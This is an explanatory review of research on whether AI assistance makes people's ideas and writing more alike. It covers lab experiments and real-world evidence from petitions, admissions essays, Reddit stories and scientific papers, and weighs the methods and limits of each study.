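In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues, 2025), AI ideas made a group's ideas more varied. The 844 volunteers, mostly from Reddit and a newsletter for creative professionals, had to think of a creative use for an everyday object, such as a shoe or a tyre.

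Before answering, each participant ranked example ideas by creativity. In the control group, the examples were the six most recent ideas from earlier participants. In the other groups, the examples also included a few or many ideas from GPT-3.5, with or without a label marking them as AI-generated. Each participant's idea then became an example for the next few people. Each chain ran for 20 participants, then restarted with ideas from an older dataset.

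Ideas were more varied in both groups that saw many AI examples than in the control group. A random measurement of variety from the AI group was higher than one from the control group about 65 percent of the time when the examples were labeled and 63 percent when they weren't (50 percent would mean no difference). Seeing only a few AI examples had little or no effect. No group's ideas were more original than the control group's, according to a model trained to predict human ratings.

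This result is compatible with Doshi and Hauser's because the control groups were different. Doshi and Hauser's unaided writers never saw one another's stories, whereas Ashkinaze and colleagues' control participants saw almost only one another's ideas, and they converged. On a 100-point scale, the distance between their ideas shrank by about 0.39 points with each step along the chain. With many AI examples, the trend was 0.53 to 0.57 points per step higher, or roughly flat. So the AI ideas seem mainly to have stopped participants from copying each other.

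Which control group is more realistic depends on the situation. Students who write application essays at home are more like Doshi and Hauser's writers. A team that posts its suggestions on a shared board is more like one of Ashkinaze and colleagues' chains. Adding a few dozen AI ideas to the board might help the team.

However, no group in the experiment saw new human ideas from outside its own chain, so we can't rule out that ideas from any outside source would have helped just as much. The participants also saw AI ideas without asking an assistant for anything. Ashkinaze and colleagues call this passive exposure and suggest that it may increase variety even if working actively with an assistant reduces it.

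Kumar, Jordan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs*, found that the ideas of different people were about equally varied whether they worked alone or had either of two kinds of AI help at the time. The study gave 460 people two minutes per object to list creative uses. One group worked alone, a second saw seven uses suggested by GPT-4o, and a third saw seven strategies from GPT-4o based on SCAMPER, a brainstorming checklist of steps such as substitute, combine and adapt.

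The most likely reason is that people ignored most of the suggestions. Those who saw seven AI ideas submitted only about five of their own, and these scored nearly half a point lower for originality, on a five-point scale, than the AI's. People also saw different suggestions, because each person's seven came at random from a pool of 20. Two people would have had about 2.5 in common on average.

The measure may also have hidden some convergence. Both experiments used the *median* distance between ideas, which is the distance for the middle pair when all pairs are ranked by distance. In the invented example of the ten writers, AI raised the number of pairs with the same plot from 2 to 13 out of 45. The middle pair would still have different plots, so the median would hardly change. Nine Build-a-Breeze Castles could likewise have little effect on the median. Ashkinaze and colleagues got similar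 results with averages, so the use of the median can't explain their finding, but it might partly explain why Kumar and colleagues found no difference.

### After the assistant is gone

If people learn habits from an assistant, their ideas could remain alike even after they stop using it. To test this, Kumar and colleagues had everyone play the video game Snake for a minute and then list uses for a new object without help. People who had earlier seen AI strategies gave ideas that were less original and more alike across the group than those of people who had worked alone. People who had seen AI ideas showed no clear after-effect.

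This effect is hard to attribute to the model. People invented SCAMPER decades before ChatGPT, and a teacher who taught the same checklist to a whole class might well make the students' ideas more alike too. The test also came only minutes after the AI help.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 university students for a month. (This is a different Liu from the author of the Reddit study.) Every day for a week, the students listed uses for an object and solved a product design problem. About half of them had ChatGPT with GPT-4 on days 2 to 6, and nobody had it on days 1 and 7. On day 30, the students listed uses for a sponge in a follow-up survey.

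| Similarity of different students' lists of uses | Never had ChatGPT | Had ChatGPT on days 2–6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2–6, average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Day 30 | 0.33 | 0.39 |

While the students had ChatGPT, their ideas scored much higher on novelty and usefulness but were clearly more alike. When they no longer had it, most of the gains in quality disappeared. The gap in similarity shrank from 0.13 to 0.03 on day 7 and was 0.06 on day 30. Liu, Zhou and colleagues report that the day-30 gap is highly significant and conclude that the homogenization persists.

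That conclusion seems too confident. Each of the 61 students' lists is used in about 30 comparisons, so the pairs provide much less information than the same number of independent pairs would. The gap was also larger after a month than after a day, which is odd because a habit would normally fade. Students who had grown used to ChatGPT may have kept using it during that month, or even used it for the survey, which they completed outside the laboratory.

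Text length, which distorted the Reddit finding, is another possible explanation for the gap. On day 30, the former ChatGPT users listed more kinds of use than the others (5.4 versus 4.3), so their lists were probably longer. On day 7, the two groups listed about the same number of kinds, and the gap was half as large as on day 30. Comparing lists of equal length would help show whether length explains the gap.

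de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined the results of several studies that tested people again after they had used AI. They also found signs of a lasting effect. But the number of such studies is small, and they call the evidence preliminary. For now, the convergence while people have an assistant is much better established than any convergence afterwards.

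### Why two meta-analyses disagree on the size

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, have estimated how much AI use reduces variety across people. They express each result in standard deviations so that different measures can be combined. Both find a reduction, but one estimate is more than twice the other.

| | Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity* | de Rooij and Biskjaer |
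|---|---|---|
| Studies of variety | 4 | 19 |
| Results pooled | 6 | 61 |
| Loss of variety, in standard deviations | 0.86 | 0.33 |
| Literature covered | up to May 2025 | 2022 to early 2026 |
| Tasks | stories, research proposals, business ideas | creative uses and similar tests, idea generation, writing, visual art |

The 0.33 comes from *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), the conference version of de Rooij and Biskjaer's work. Suppose we score texts by how similar they are to the rest of their group, then pick one assisted and one unaided text at random. The assisted text would have the higher score half the time if there were no effect, about 59 percent of the time with an effect of 0.33, and about 73 percent of the time with an effect of 0.86.

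Holzner and colleagues' estimate for the variety of ideas rests on only four of the 28 studies in their meta-analysis, with 1,017 of the 8,214 people. Most of the studies measure how creative the ideas are, not how much they vary. The estimate's 95 percent interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33, and without one outlier the estimate falls to 0.66.

The choice of studies also pushes the estimate up. One of the four seems to be in the wrong group, because it compares stories by 59 people with stories by 60 models, while the other three compare unaided people with people who had AI help. Models on their own would normally show a bigger loss of variety, since people can reject or rework what a model suggests. The estimate also leaves out Ashkinaze and colleagues' finding that AI ideas increased variety, although Holzner and colleagues used the same experiment to compare the creativity of people and AI.

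Two of the six results come from Doshi and Hauser, who compared both of their AI groups with the same 95 unaided writers. These two results aren't independent, because an unusually varied set of unaided stories would inflate both. De Rooij and Biskjaer use a statistical model that accounts for several results coming from one study.

Their own pool is broader, which probably lowers the average effect. It includes tests such as listing uses for an object, where the effect was weaker, and comparisons of essays and artworks from before and after AI tools became common, where it was small. Many people in the "after" groups may not have used AI at all, which would dilute any effect. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) describes these comparisons and the four types of task.

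For a typical experiment, 0.33 is therefore the better estimate. But the studies differ so much that neither average predicts a particular case well. In Holzner and colleagues' analysis, the true effects vary around the average with a standard deviation of about 0.56. If that is right, it would not be very surprising if a new study found no loss of variety, or a loss twice as large as the average.

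The results differ between studies partly because the tasks differ. De Rooij and Biskjaer found the most convergence when people had to generate ideas for a specific problem, such as how to improve public transport, and less on very open tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A specific problem has fewer good answers, and people may rely more on the assistant to find one. The lower convergence on open tasks fits the results of Ashkinaze and colleagues and of Kumar and colleagues, who asked for uses of everyday objects and found no narrowing while people could see AI ideas.

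But the task can't be the whole explanation, because the students in Liu, Zhou and colleagues' experiment also listed uses for everyday objects, and their ideas became much more alike. They used ChatGPT itself, whereas participants in the other two experiments only saw a list of ideas that they could easily ignore.

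## What makes the loss larger or smaller

Experiments on writing and brainstorming with AI have found anything from a large loss of variety to none, and differences between tasks explain only part of that range. Experiments that change one feature of the AI's help at a time can explain more. Only one of those described here compared writing with a base model to writing with a tuned one. The others changed how people used tuned models, for example by varying whether the person or the AI came up with the idea. If two groups use the same model and only one loses variety, alignment alone can't explain the loss.

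### Writing with a base model and with a tuned one

The 2023 experiment by Padmakumar and He is still the most direct test of whether alignment makes people's ideas more alike. They hired 38 freelance writers in the United States to write essays of about 300 words on ten topics, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics: one alone, one with the base model GPT-3, and one with a version of InstructGPT. This produced 300 essays, ten for each topic in each condition.

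Both models worked as autocomplete. When a writer pressed Tab, five possible continuations appeared, and the writer could accept one, edit it or ignore them all. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per essay.

Padmakumar and He measured similarity with Rouge-L, which scores two texts from 0 to 1 according to the longest sequence of words they share in the same order. They applied it to the full essays and to lists of key points that GPT-3.5 had extracted from them. They also grouped similar key points to count the repeats.

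| | Alone | With GPT-3 | With InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of key points | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Similarity of full essays | 0.150 | 0.152 | 0.162 |
| Key points that repeat another (fairly strict grouping) | 6% | 7% | 12% |
| Key points that repeat another (loosest grouping) | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| Five-word phrases that repeat another | 0.9% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The InstructGPT essays were significantly more alike than those in either other condition. Length doesn't explain this, since essays in all three conditions averaged between 368 and 381 words.

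The essays written with GPT-3 were not significantly more alike than the unaided ones, but the base model may still have had an effect. On the two similarity scores, the increase with GPT-3 was between a fifth and a third as large as with InstructGPT. With the loosest grouping of key points, it was more than half as large as with InstructGPT.

The writing platform recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could tell which text came from the model. The phrases that writers typed themselves were about equally repetitive whether they wrote alone, with GPT-3 or with InstructGPT. The writers' own key points were also about equally similar with either model, while the points from InstructGPT were more alike than those from GPT-3. The narrowing therefore came mainly from text the model supplied, not from people changing how they wrote. But Padmakumar and He could not fairly compare the writers'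 own points with those in the unaided essays, so both models may have influenced people's arguments to a similar degree.

InstructGPT offered five suggestions at a time, and these were nearly twice as similar to one another as GPT-3's (0.20 versus 0.11), yet the similarity of the essays' key points rose by only 8 percent. One reason may be that people wrote most of the text. About 40 percent of the key points in a typical essay came from the model, so if we pair each point in one such essay with each point in another, both points come from the model in only 16 percent of the pairs.

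### How far that result goes

Writers didn't rely more on InstructGPT than on GPT-3, even though tuning usually makes a model more useful. Heavier reliance therefore doesn't explain any greater similarity among the InstructGPT essays. Writers accepted about 70 percent of the suggestions from either model, and GPT-3 wrote slightly more of the average essay (36 percent, compared with 32 percent for InstructGPT). A small check of ten essays per condition also found no clear difference in quality.

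The models' equal usefulness makes the comparison cleaner but less realistic. A base model can continue an essay quite well, but it is a poor chat assistant. If people chatting with one ignored most of what it wrote, their ideas would stay varied because they were getting little help.

The two models also differed in pretraining as well as tuning. The InstructGPT version, text-davinci-003, belonged to OpenAI's later GPT-3.5 series, which had a newer base model trained on code as well as text. Some of the difference between the conditions could therefore come from pretraining.

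Another weakness is the small sample of ten essays per topic in each condition. Padmakumar and He also tested the similarity scores as if they were independent, although each essay's score depends on the other essays in its set. This makes the result look more certain than it is. Their test of the number of distinct key points avoids this problem by repeatedly reshuffling the essays between conditions, and it also found significantly less variety with InstructGPT. But it doesn't account for each writer having contributed between three and nine essays.

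No published study appears to have repeated this comparison with current models. The closest is *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, a writing experiment with 247 participants and essay topics from the same New York Times series. Participants wrote alone, with one general assistant (either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), or with two assistants that had different roles and ran on different models. Two assistants preserved more variety of ideas across writers than one did. The single-assistant group was split between two companies' models, so spreading a group over two models doesn't seem to be enough to produce this gain. Nobody used a base model, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from tuning.

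### Who comes up with the idea

In Padmakumar and He's experiment, a suggestion supplied both an idea and its wording. Dong and Yakura separated the two in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026). They had 644 people write metaphors for four experiences, such as living in a messy room or sitting through a boring class. Each answer had a metaphor ("It feels like…") and a short explanation of why it fit.

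One group wrote metaphors without AI. A second group saw five metaphors with explanations from GPT-4o before writing their own. A third group wrote their own metaphor first, then saw five explanations for it from GPT-4o. About half of the participants were native English speakers, and the rest had 34 native languages among them.

Like Doshi and Hauser, Dong and Yakura measured how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on its topic in the same condition, so higher numbers mean less variety.

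| | Native English writers | Non-native writers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.421 | 0.398 |
| AI supplies ideas | 0.457 | 0.451 |
| AI explains the writer's own idea | 0.426 | 0.409 |

The metaphors became clearly more alike when the AI supplied ideas, but were statistically indistinguishable from the unaided ones when it only helped to explain the writer's own idea. Dong and Yakura registered this comparison in advance, which reduces the risk that they picked a favourable analysis afterwards.

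They conclude that variety survives if people supply the ideas and AI polishes the expression. But the study's design made this result likely. The main measure covers only the metaphor, and GPT-4o didn't change the metaphor in the third group, except to translate it for some non-native writers. The result shows that expecting help with the explanation didn't make people's ideas more alike, but it doesn't show that an idea would stay distinctive if an AI rewrote it.

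When Dong and Yakura measured each metaphor together with its explanation, the answers were more alike in both AI groups than in the unaided group, and the two AI groups did not differ significantly. Dong and Yakura attribute the greater similarity to a shared style, but some of it could also be in the reasoning. Two people might compare a messy room to a shipwreck for different reasons, one because nothing is where it belongs and the other because there is always something worth salvaging.

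### Native and non-native writers

Without AI, the non-native writers' metaphors were further from the average than the native writers' were, so they added more variety to the combined pool. This doesn't necessarily mean that non-native writers differed more among themselves. The gap between the two groups was 0.024 without AI and 0.018 when AI explained people's own ideas, both statistically significant. When AI supplied the ideas, the gap was 0.006, which was not significant.

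The evidence that AI ideas made both groups' metaphors more alike is much stronger than the evidence that they affected one group more. The non-native writers' extra contribution appeared to shrink with AI ideas, but the direct test of whether the gap changed was not significant (p = 0.28), so the difference could be due to chance.

With AI help, 228 non-native writers could work with GPT-4o in their own language and get an English translation at the end, and 84 did. Their metaphors were slightly further from the average than those of non-native writers who used English (0.421 versus 0.427, where lower means further). Native writers with AI help averaged 0.442. Dong and Yakura suggest that writers should think in their own language and translate late. This is easy to try, but the evidence for it is weak because the difference between the two non-native groups is small and people who chose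 their own language may have differed from the others in other ways.

### Where a person works in a chain of AI writers

An AI system can also do most of the writing and leave only one role to a person. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, studied this with stories written in six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. In one condition, a different person did each step, and in another, GPT-4 Turbo did them all. In the other four conditions, people filled one role (planner, writer, reviewer or reviser) and GPT-4 Turbo did the rest. The 333 participants contributed to 427 versions of stories, with 23 to 29 chains in each condition.

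The diversity score was the average cosine distance between stories for the same prompt in the same condition, so higher numbers mean more variety. Stories from all-human chains averaged 0.53, compared with 0.19 for all-AI chains. But readers rated the AI stories as more creative, giving them an average of 5.10 out of 7, while the human stories averaged 4.35.

| People's role in an otherwise AI chain | Diversity of the final stories |
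|---|---|
| Revising | 0.40 |
| Planning | 0.36 |
| Writing the draft | 0.28 |
| Reviewing | 0.21 |

All four mixed conditions produced less varied final stories than the all-human chains. Human reviewers made almost no difference, probably because the AI reviser could ignore their comments. This suggests that when an AI does the work and a person only comments on it, the comments may do little to preserve variety.

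The first drafts were about equally varied whether a person had written the plan or the draft. More surprisingly, by the end of the AI revisions, the chains with human drafts had lost nearly twice as much variety as those with human plans (0.076 versus 0.04). A likely reason is that the human writers worked from AI plans, so their drafts had more similar plots and differed more in style. In the all-AI chains, 44 percent of the operations on story elements were paraphrases. Paraphrasing mostly keeps the plot but replaces the wording, so it would remove variety of style more readily than variety of plot.

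These results fit Dong and Yakura's finding that it helps if people supply the ideas, but they also show that some variety is still lost. Li and colleagues measured whole stories, including everything the AI wrote, whereas Dong and Yakura's main measure covered only the metaphors.

Stories were more diverse when people did the revising than when they did the planning or writing, but revising also involved more human work, with two people per chain instead of one, and no AI step came after them. The human-revised stories also had the lowest average creativity rating of the mixed conditions, at 4.54, although the differences in creativity between these conditions were not statistically significant.

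Two of Li and colleagues' choices probably exaggerate the gap in variety between human and AI stories. They ran GPT-4 Turbo at a temperature of 0.5 with a fixed random seed, which would make its stories more alike. With a temperature of 1 and changing seeds, the AI stories were more varied, but still less varied than the human ones. Li and colleagues also removed off-topic stories about a dragon and a world without pain, which several participants in different chains had submitted. They suspected the stories came from an outside source, which is a good reason to exclude them, but removing repeated stories also makes the human stories look more varied.

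### What writers get rewarded for

In most real work, nobody assigns these roles, so people decide how much to take from an assistant. In Dong and Yakura's study, a separate group of 351 people rated the metaphors on a 100-point scale without knowing who had used AI. AI ideas raised native writers' scores for novelty and surprise by about 5 points, and raised scores for fit and explanation by 3 to 4 points for both native and non-native writers. AI help with explanations alone gave native writers smaller gains in novelty and non-native writers almost none on either score. A writer who cares only about individual ratings therefore has a reason to use AI ideas, even though they make the pool of metaphors less varied.

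*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* describes two randomized trials that tested whether different rewards would change the loss of diversity. In the first, 200 people wrote short stories, and in the second, 400 people wrote pitches of 100 to 125 words for a digital camera. Half of the participants in each trial could chat freely with GPT-5 mini, and the rest wrote alone. Half of each group expected a bonus for originality, in a contest that only the top entries could win. The other half expected a bonus for technical quality, which anyone could earn by meeting a set standard.

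In the camera trial, AI users who expected a reward for originality wrote more varied pitches than those who expected a reward for quality. The difference was significant on six of seven embedding measures. In the story trial, most measures differed in the same direction, but not significantly. That trial had only 50 people in each group. Everyone in it had also planned their story without AI before writing, so there may have been less variety to recover.

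Rewarding originality reduced the loss but didn't eliminate it. In 19 of 28 tests across both trials and both kinds of reward, texts by AI users were significantly more alike than texts by people writing alone.

The people rewarded for originality still used the AI but copied less from it. In the typical camera pitch, 67 percent of the three-word phrases came from the AI when the reward was for originality, compared with 87 percent when it was for quality. This could make a large difference to how similar the pitches are. If we pick one phrase at random from each of two typical pitches, both come from the AI about 45 percent of the time with the originality reward and 76 percent with the quality reward.

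In the story trial, people who copied less of the AI's text wrote stories about as varied as those of people without AI. The difference in copying probably explains much of the effect, but the trials can't prove it because the researchers didn't randomly assign how much people copied. People who rejected the AI's text may have had more distinctive ideas to begin with.

Some of the difference between the two reward conditions may come from the quality reward making pitches more alike, rather than from the originality reward making them more varied. Writers in the quality condition knew that originality would not count, and the standard for camera pitches rewarded complete product information, so they had good reason to mention the same features as everyone else. A group with no particular reward would help separate the two effects.

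Rewarding originality modestly lowered technical quality, as scored by another AI model. But at every quality score from 5 to 8 out of 8, camera pitches written for the originality reward were more varied than other pitches with the same score, so the extra variety wasn't just a result of worse writing.

The people who copied the most tended to have used AI for writing more often in the past. This is only a correlation, but it gives little reason to expect the loss to shrink as people gain experience with AI.

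### Whose writing people converge on

A fall in variety can affect some people's writing more than others' if everyone moves towards what one group already writes. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, a celebrity or public figure, and a festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks off. Some wrote alone, while others got autocomplete suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

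GPT-4o often suggested pizza or sushi as the favourite food and Christmas as the favourite festival. Although participants accepted only about 12 percent of the suggestions they saw, the accepted text made up 53 percent of the average Indian participant's writing and 42 percent of the average American's. Indian participants also edited or deleted accepted suggestions in slightly more of their texts than American participants did, perhaps because the suggestions fitted them less well.

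With AI, texts became more similar within each country, and the Indian participants' writing also moved towards the Americans'. Agarwal and colleagues found that even when Indian participants wrote about their own food and festivals, the AI suggestions led them to describe these from a Western point of view, with less cultural detail. A measure of the average similarity within each country would miss the convergence between countries, because two groups can become more alike even if the variety within each stays the same.

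Part of the cause is in the model, which suggested Western answers by default. The experiment didn't include a base model, so it can't show whether alignment is responsible. A model that learned mostly from American and European text might make the same suggestions before any assistant training.

The rest of the cause is how the product used the model. Agarwal and colleagues found in a preliminary test that GPT-4o gave Indian suggestions when the text already had an Indian context. In Dierking and colleagues' terms, the model had a narrow default but was steerable. The autocomplete offered a suggestion whenever the writer paused for a tenth of a second, so someone who had typed only "My favorite food is" could see "pizza" before naming a dish. If it had waited for a few more words, the model would probably have pulled Indian writers less towards Western answers.

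## Evidence from real use

In most experiments on AI and idea diversity, a few hundred people do a short task that matters little to them. Outside the laboratory, people choose when to use an assistant, and they often care a great deal about the result. Researchers have looked for a loss of variety in petitions, university applications, news articles, scientific papers and product proposals. These studies cover far more text than the experiments do, but most of them did not randomly assign AI use, so other changes could explain part of their findings.

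### Petitions with and without a writing tool

In 2023 the petition website Change.org added a tool, built on an OpenAI model, that drafts a petition from a short description of a cause. Users in the United States, Britain and Canada got full access on 2 October 2023, and Australians got it about eleven weeks later. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used this delay as a natural experiment. They measured how petitions changed in the three countries with access and subtracted the change in Australia over the same weeks. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that affected all four countries equally, such as a general increase in ChatGPT use.

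Before the tool was introduced, petitions from the same country and week had an average cosine similarity of 0.240. Access to the tool raised this by 0.056, or 23 percent (95 percent interval 0.049 to 0.063). This average includes petitions by people who had access to the tool but did not use it. Corpus and colleagues estimate that slightly over half of the petitions written with access came from the tool. If the share was exactly half, and only pairs in which both petitions came from the tool became more alike, then those pairs, a quarter of the total, would have become about 0.22 more similar, nearly doubling their score.

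The news is unlikely to explain the increase. The war in Gaza began five days after the launch and may have inspired more petitions in some countries than in others. But the increase stayed at about 0.05 for all eleven weeks, whereas on Reddit, major events no longer affected similarity by the sixth week.

Text length is a more serious concern. The tool added 54 words to the median petition, which had been 110 words long, and some encoders score longer texts as more alike regardless of their content. The comparison with Australia can't remove this problem, because the tool caused the extra length, which therefore appeared only where people had access to it. The main analysis doesn't adjust for length either.

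Liu and Shu's tests on Reddit comments give a rough idea of the possible error. Similarity under the encoder BGE rose by about 0.04 for each doubling of length. If OpenAI's encoder behaved the same way, the petitions' greater length would account for about 0.02 of the 0.056 increase. If it behaved like mpnet, length would have made almost no difference. Length therefore probably explains less than half of the increase, but confirming this would require a length-only placebo on the petitions themselves.

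Much of the convergence may be in style, since the causes still came from users, who had to tell the tool what their petition was about. Verbs like "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles, where "stop" and "let" had been among the most used, and the titles became less specific. The text also became harder to read, by about one and a half US school grades.

Independent raters scored the petitions written with access to the tool almost one standard deviation higher on both writing quality and persuasiveness. Yet these petitions attracted no more support. The share that received a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points (interval −6.4 to +1.3), and the share with at least ten signatures didn't improve.

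Corpus and colleagues also followed 4,611 people who wrote more than one petition. Among those who gained access to the tool between their first and second petitions, the odds of getting a comment fell by 25 percent. But second petitions tended to do worse even when access didn't change. The odds fell by 17 percent among people who never had the tool, though that decline could be due to chance, and by 34 percent among people who had it both times. The evidence that the tool failed to help is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

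Corpus and colleagues suggest that better writing didn't bring more support because the drafts lacked local knowledge, because readers suspected AI, or because people put less effort into promoting a petition they hadn't really written. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, and it didn't test whether the sameness of the petitions put readers off.

Every draft also came from one model with one hidden prompt. People who ask a chatbot for help in their own words would probably get more varied petitions.

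### Admissions essays

Applicants to selective universities have good reason to want their essays to stand out, so we might expect them to resist convergence. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants before and after ChatGPT's release. The essays came from four US universities, according to another version of the paper, *LLM-Era College Admissions Essays Exhibit Paradoxical Semantic Trends*.

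After ChatGPT's release, the essays used more varied words but expressed less varied ideas. The sentences within an essay became closer in meaning, and so did the essays of different applicants. For example, two applicants might both describe learning perseverance from a sports injury, each with a richer vocabulary than earlier applicants. The petitions also became more alike, while the vocabulary within a typical petition became about 6 percent more varied.

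Raters considered the later essays more creative, which a statistical analysis attributed to their more varied wording. The same was true when raters considered many essays together. Having someone read all the essays may therefore not be enough to judge how diverse the ideas are, because readers can mistake varied wording for varied ideas.

The main weakness of the comparison is that ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so there is no equivalent of Australia. *Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version with over 160,000 essays, reports checks that ruled out existing trends and the pandemic as explanations. But in June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's release, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, while still allowing universities to consider what applicants wrote about how race had affected their lives. This may have led more minority applicants to write about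 similar themes, which could explain why the shift was largest among racial and linguistic minorities. Heavier use of AI by people who are less confident in English could produce the same pattern.

Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI again made the words more varied and the ideas less varied. To Vima, a Greek newspaper, describes experiments in which students took essays they had written before ChatGPT and had AI either revise them or write new ones. The revised essays stayed more distinct than the new ones, which fits Dong and Yakura's finding that more variety remains when people supply the ideas. These experiments make AI a plausible cause of the change in real essays, but they can't measure how much of that change it caused. The large sample of real essays doesn't help, because even a very small shift would be statistically significant.

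Being rated more creative doesn't necessarily get an applicant admitted. *The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (2026) found that applicants estimated to have used more AI in their admissions essays were less likely to be admitted, and that the penalty differed between socioeconomic groups. It controlled for academic credentials and writing style, but heavy AI users may still have had weaker applications in ways the data don't record.

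### Rewriting old texts, and trends in new ones

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026) draws on more than 880,000 texts and mostly studies style. Its best-known finding is that language models reduced the variance of writing complexity by 21 to 50 percent when they rewrote old texts. This figure does not measure a change in what people publish.

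Sourati and colleagues had three models either rephrase or improve the grammar and syntax of 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 computer science papers from before ChatGPT's release. They then compared how much the texts' writing complexity scores varied before and after the changes. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's rounded variances.

| Model and instruction | Change in variance, science papers | Change in variance, Reddit stories |
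|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, rephrase | −22% | −31% |
| GPT-3.5, improve grammar | −21% | −25% |
| Gemini Pro, rephrase | −21% | −16% (not significant) |
| Gemini Pro, improve grammar | −18% | −24% |
| Llama 3, rephrase | −29% | −51% |
| Llama 3, improve grammar | +23% | −24% |

Variance fell in eleven of the twelve cases, and significantly in ten. The exception was Llama 3's corrections to the science papers, which increased the variance in complexity. That increase was significant in only one of the two statistical tests that Sourati and colleagues used.

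The rewriting kept most of the content. The cosine similarity between the original and the new version was above 0.95 in 87 percent of cases. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the encoder, OpenAI's ada-002, often gives even unrelated texts scores of around 0.7. The examples in the paper are more convincing. A passage about a captive strapped to a wooden chair went through twelve kinds of rewriting, and every version still described a captive struggling against the straps.

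Rewriting did remove some information about the writers. Sourati and colleagues trained programs to predict traits such as age, gender and politics from people's writing. The programs were less accurate on the rewritten texts, and their errors leaned toward predicting that the writer was older, male or a Democrat. This resembles the convergence on Western writing that Agarwal and colleagues found, although here it appears only in the programs' predictions.

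In the rewriting test, a model processed every text and nobody rejected its changes. Real writing includes both assisted and unassisted texts. If a model makes every text it rewrites more complex, for example, rewriting half of a pool could increase the pool's variance in complexity, because it would then combine two groups with different averages.

To find out what happened in practice, Sourati and colleagues tracked the variance of complexity month by month in about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 articles from the local news site Patch and 80,000 computer science papers. After ChatGPT's release, variance declined in all three, but the details make AI a less certain explanation:

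- In the science papers, variance was already falling before ChatGPT. The decline became steeper afterwards, with no sudden drop.
- In the Reddit stories, there was no significant immediate change, but variance then began to fall faster.
- At Patch, variance had been rising slightly and dropped as soon as ChatGPT came out. It seems unlikely that enough local reporters adopted ChatGPT in its first weeks to cause this. A change in the mix of articles could have had the same effect.

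Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of texts that a detector flagged as AI-written predicted later changes in variance. It did for the science papers and the Reddit stories, but not for Patch. The Reddit result is fragile because the model estimates about 40 coefficients from 63 months of data. Only 24 months of the series came after ChatGPT's release, and most of the texts flagged before then were probably written by people.

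The rewriting test is therefore good evidence that these models can reduce variation in writing style, but the trends only weakly indicate how much this has already happened.

### Scientific papers

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences, dating from 1980 to 2025. The researchers trained a language model to identify papers whose research used AI. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who didn't, received nearly five times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.4 years sooner. But the papers that used AI covered a 4.6 percent narrower range of topics than those that didn't.

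To measure the range, Hao and colleagues drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field. They converted the papers into embeddings, found the centre of each set and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper. They repeated this 1,000 times. A single unusual paper can determine the farthest distance, but AI research was also more concentrated on a measure of how evenly papers spread over topics. When they divided the sciences into more than 200 subfields, the AI papers had a narrower range in over 70 percent of them.

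This resembles Doshi and Hauser's result on a much larger scale, with individuals gaining while the group's work narrows. But most of the AI in these papers was nothing like a chat assistant. Support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and convolutional neural networks, which are used mainly on images, were among the most common methods. A biologist who used one of these to classify cells in 2012 got no suggestions from it about what to study next.

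Hao and colleagues instead attribute the concentration to AI methods working best where data is plentiful, which attracts scientists to those topics. They report that the patterns in papers from the ChatGPT era are consistent with earlier periods, but they call this part of the analysis preliminary.

It is also unclear whether science as a whole has narrowed. Hao and colleagues write that AI adoption "shrinks" the range of topics, but they compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't, and only 0.75 percent of the papers used AI. Adding a narrower group of papers to the literature doesn't remove any topics from it. Science would narrow only if scientists gave up other topics to work on those that suit AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

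Papers that share any method might also cover fewer topics than papers chosen without regard to method. Studies that use electron microscopes, for example, are limited to things that can be examined with one. Comparing AI with other research tools would show whether AI is unusual in this respect.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) reached a similar result with a different way of identifying AI research. It covered 227 million works in 46 fields, separated papers that used AI as a method from those that only mentioned it, and found that research using AI was concentrated in fewer topics. Hao and colleagues' result is therefore less likely to depend on how they classified papers. However, both studies used the same database, and both compared groups of papers whose authors had chosen for themselves whether to use AI.

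AI can also widen the range of research. Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins, including many that nobody had determined by experiment. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that AlphaFold increased basic research on proteins without a known structure by 15 to 40 percent relative to proteins that already had one. AlphaFold supplied information where it had been scarce, so scientists had less reason to stay with well-studied proteins.

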